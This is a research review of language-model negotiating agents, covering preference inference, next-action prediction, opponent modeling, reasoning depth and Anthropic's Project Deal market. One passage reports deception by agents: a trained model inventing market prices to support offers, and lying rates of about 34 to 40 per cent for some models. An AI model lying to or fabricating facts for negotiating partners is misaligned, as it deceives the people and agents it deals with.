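Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, compared a small language model's ability to infer what its negotiating partner wants with its ability to predict what the partner will do next. Before training with a method called SocialRL, the model, Qwen3-4B, inferred preferences correctly about 62 per cent of the time and predicted the partner's next action correctly about 54 per cent of the time.

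Asking the untrained model to write down both judgements lowered its average score in four negotiation games from 0.454 to 0.353, on a scale from 0 to 1. Hua and colleagues then trained it on examples from GPT-5.2 that included the two judgements as well as the negotiating moves. Its average score rose to 0.546, compared with 0.500 for a version trained on the moves alone.

The trained versions that were better at predicting the next action also negotiated better, while how accurately they inferred preferences had little relation to their results. This fits Stalnaker's view that knowing a partner's preferences is useful only for predicting its actions.

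But the comparison is biased towards prediction, because training improved next-action accuracy by about 30 percentage points, while accuracy at inferring preferences rose only to between 63 and 71 per cent. Inference accuracy varied too little to explain much of the variation in results, even if the skill is important. Good negotiating may also make a partner easier to predict, for example because the partner accepts more offers. A stronger test would improve one skill while holding the other fixed.

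### Newer models

Some newer models reach far better deals than the agents in Li and colleagues' audit. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had pairs of copies of the same model negotiate a job offer in an exercise from a business school course. They measured the share of the largest possible joint gain that each pair achieved and compared it with the results of 23 pairs of business students, who averaged 87.4 per cent.

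| Model | Share of the joint gain | With added support |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.4% | 94.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.5% | 89.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 90.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% | 86.0% |

One added module tracked the negotiation and inferred the partner's preferences, and another planned strategy. The modules helped the weaker models most. Some of the improvement may have come from the planning, and a high joint gain doesn't prove that either agent had a correct model of its partner. Still, GPT-5's result suggests that the wasteful deals in the audit don't reflect a general limit of language models.

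GPT-5.5, the newest model in Hua and colleagues' comparisons, averaged 0.708 across six games, compared with 0.613 for GPT-5.2. These scores measure how well the models negotiated, not how well they understood their partners. Developers have since released stronger models. Li and colleagues don't name the models they audited, so it is unclear from their audit whether the projection they found occurs in the latest models.

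### Estimating preferences during a negotiation

Instead of relying on a language model's overall impression, an agent can use the model to interpret individual statements and then calculate what they imply. Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, gave agents a list of hypotheses about each partner's preferences. After each turn, an agent updates the probability of every hypothesis $h$ using the partner's latest offer $d_t$ and the preference $z_t$ that the language model finds in its message:

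$$P(h \mid d_t, z_t) \propto P(d_t \mid h)\,P(z_t \mid h)\,P(h).$$

The method assumes that partners start with ambitious offers and gradually concede, and that the more an issue matters to them, the more likely they are to stress it. Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that cost makes up 60 per cent or 30 per cent of its partner's concerns. If the partner says that cost is important, the 60 per cent hypothesis becomes twice as likely as the 30 per cent one. If the partner's offer is twice as likely under the 30 per cent hypothesis, the two pieces of evidence cancel out.

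Konishi and colleagues tested the method on six GPT-4.1 agents negotiating over a sports facility. Of the 720 possible deals, only three were acceptable to all six. The table gives the results of 500 negotiations per method, with every agent using the same method. The last column shows the average squared error in the lead agent's estimates of the others' scores.

| Method | All six agreed | Error |
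|---|---|---|
| No explicit estimates | 37% | – |
| Language model estimates the scores directly | 32% | 163 |
| Calculation from offers only | 56% | 189 |
| Calculation from offers and statements | 62% | 159 |

Using statements as well as offers improved the estimates and the rate of agreement, but accuracy alone doesn't explain the results. The language model's direct estimates were almost as accurate as the full method's, but agents that used them reached agreement about half as often as agents that used the full method, and less often than agents with no explicit estimates. Konishi and colleagues suggest that the full method did well because its errors were spread more evenly across partners. That can't be the whole explanation, since the offers-only method had the most uneven errors and still came second.

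The method also assumes that partners' statements are broadly truthful, which may become less realistic as agents get better at negotiating. Before training, Hua and colleagues' model revealed its private target price in 52.7 per cent of its messages when buying a used item. After learning from examples, it revealed the price in 1.0 per cent of messages, and it sometimes invented market prices to support its offers. Zhu and colleagues reported lying rates of about 34 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 40 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. An agent could give less weight to statements that conflict with a partner's offers, as Konishi and colleagues propose, or the designers could use an incentive-compatible mechanism to remove the reason to lie.

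### Reasoning at different depths

Agents that know each other's objectives perfectly can still fail to coordinate if they reason about each other to the wrong depth. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, tested this with Llama-3.3-70B in games where both agents always receive the same reward. In one game, each agent chooses A or B in each of 15 rounds, and they get 5 points whenever their choices differ. The researchers started both agents on the same option, so exactly one had to switch.

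An agent at depth 0 treats its partner's last move as fixed, so it switches. An agent at depth 1 expects its partner to switch, so it stays. Two agents at depth 0 switch together every round and never score, and two at depth 1 never switch. But an agent at depth 0 and one at depth 1 coordinate immediately and earn the maximum of 75 points. The best match is therefore a partner one level away. An agent at depth 2 expects its partner to stay, so it switches, and it also never scores with a partner at depth 0.

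The same pattern appeared when the agents had to pass each other on a grid and when they cooked together in Overcooked. In Overcooked, well-matched pairs finished in 44 to 51 steps on average, while mismatched pairs took 84 to 100, the maximum allowed. When Mu and colleagues added a third option to the choice game and made the model's answers more random, depth mattered less. One well-matched pair then did worse than four of the five mismatched pairs, at least when the agents could see only each other's last move.

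Mu and colleagues also built an agent that estimates its partner's depth from its past moves. In the original choice game, it scored at least 70 points with partners of any fixed depth. Two such agents scored zero together if each always acted on its best estimate, because they kept adapting in the same way. A version that chose among its estimates at random, favouring those that had predicted well, scored about 68. These experiments didn't involve conflicting preferences, so they don't show how much depth matters in a negotiation.

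### Agents trading for real people

*Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a market in which 69 Anthropic employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings in December 2025. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade and at what price. The agents then negotiated without consulting them and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic also ran three other versions for comparison. In two of the four versions, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5.

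Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than Haiku did, and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price in the market was $12. People rated the two models' deals almost equally fair, with averages of 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in another, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku.

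The study measured prices, sales and satisfaction, but not whether the agents understood what their partners wanted. Opus may have done better because it understood its partners or because it made better opening offers. For example, it asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 after several buyers competed, while Haiku asked $40 and sold it for $35. The agents could also misjudge the people they represented. One bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned, so the seller's agent could have modelled the buying agent perfectly and still been wrong about what the buyer himself wanted.

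Direct tests of predictions about real people are also rare. *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap* (Jiang and Wang, 2026) examined 113 works on systems that model others, 25 of which used language models. None of those 25 compared a model's forecast with a real person's response to a move that the system or the experimenter had chosen. Two other studies made this comparison, one on tutoring and one on trust in robots. Jiang and Wang don't claim that their sample represents the whole field.

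People often make concessions when they already expect a deal, so a model trained on recorded negotiations might learn that agreement follows concessions without learning whether a concession would change a reluctant partner's mind. Jiang and Wang propose an experiment in which a system forecasts a person's response to both a concession and a restatement of its offer, then sends one at random so that the choice doesn't depend on whether a deal already seems likely. The forecast would have to be more accurate than both a forecast that ignored the chosen move and one that ignored the conversation. This would test whether the system can predict the person's next response, but to check its model of the person's preferences, the researchers would also have to ask the person to rank the possible deals.
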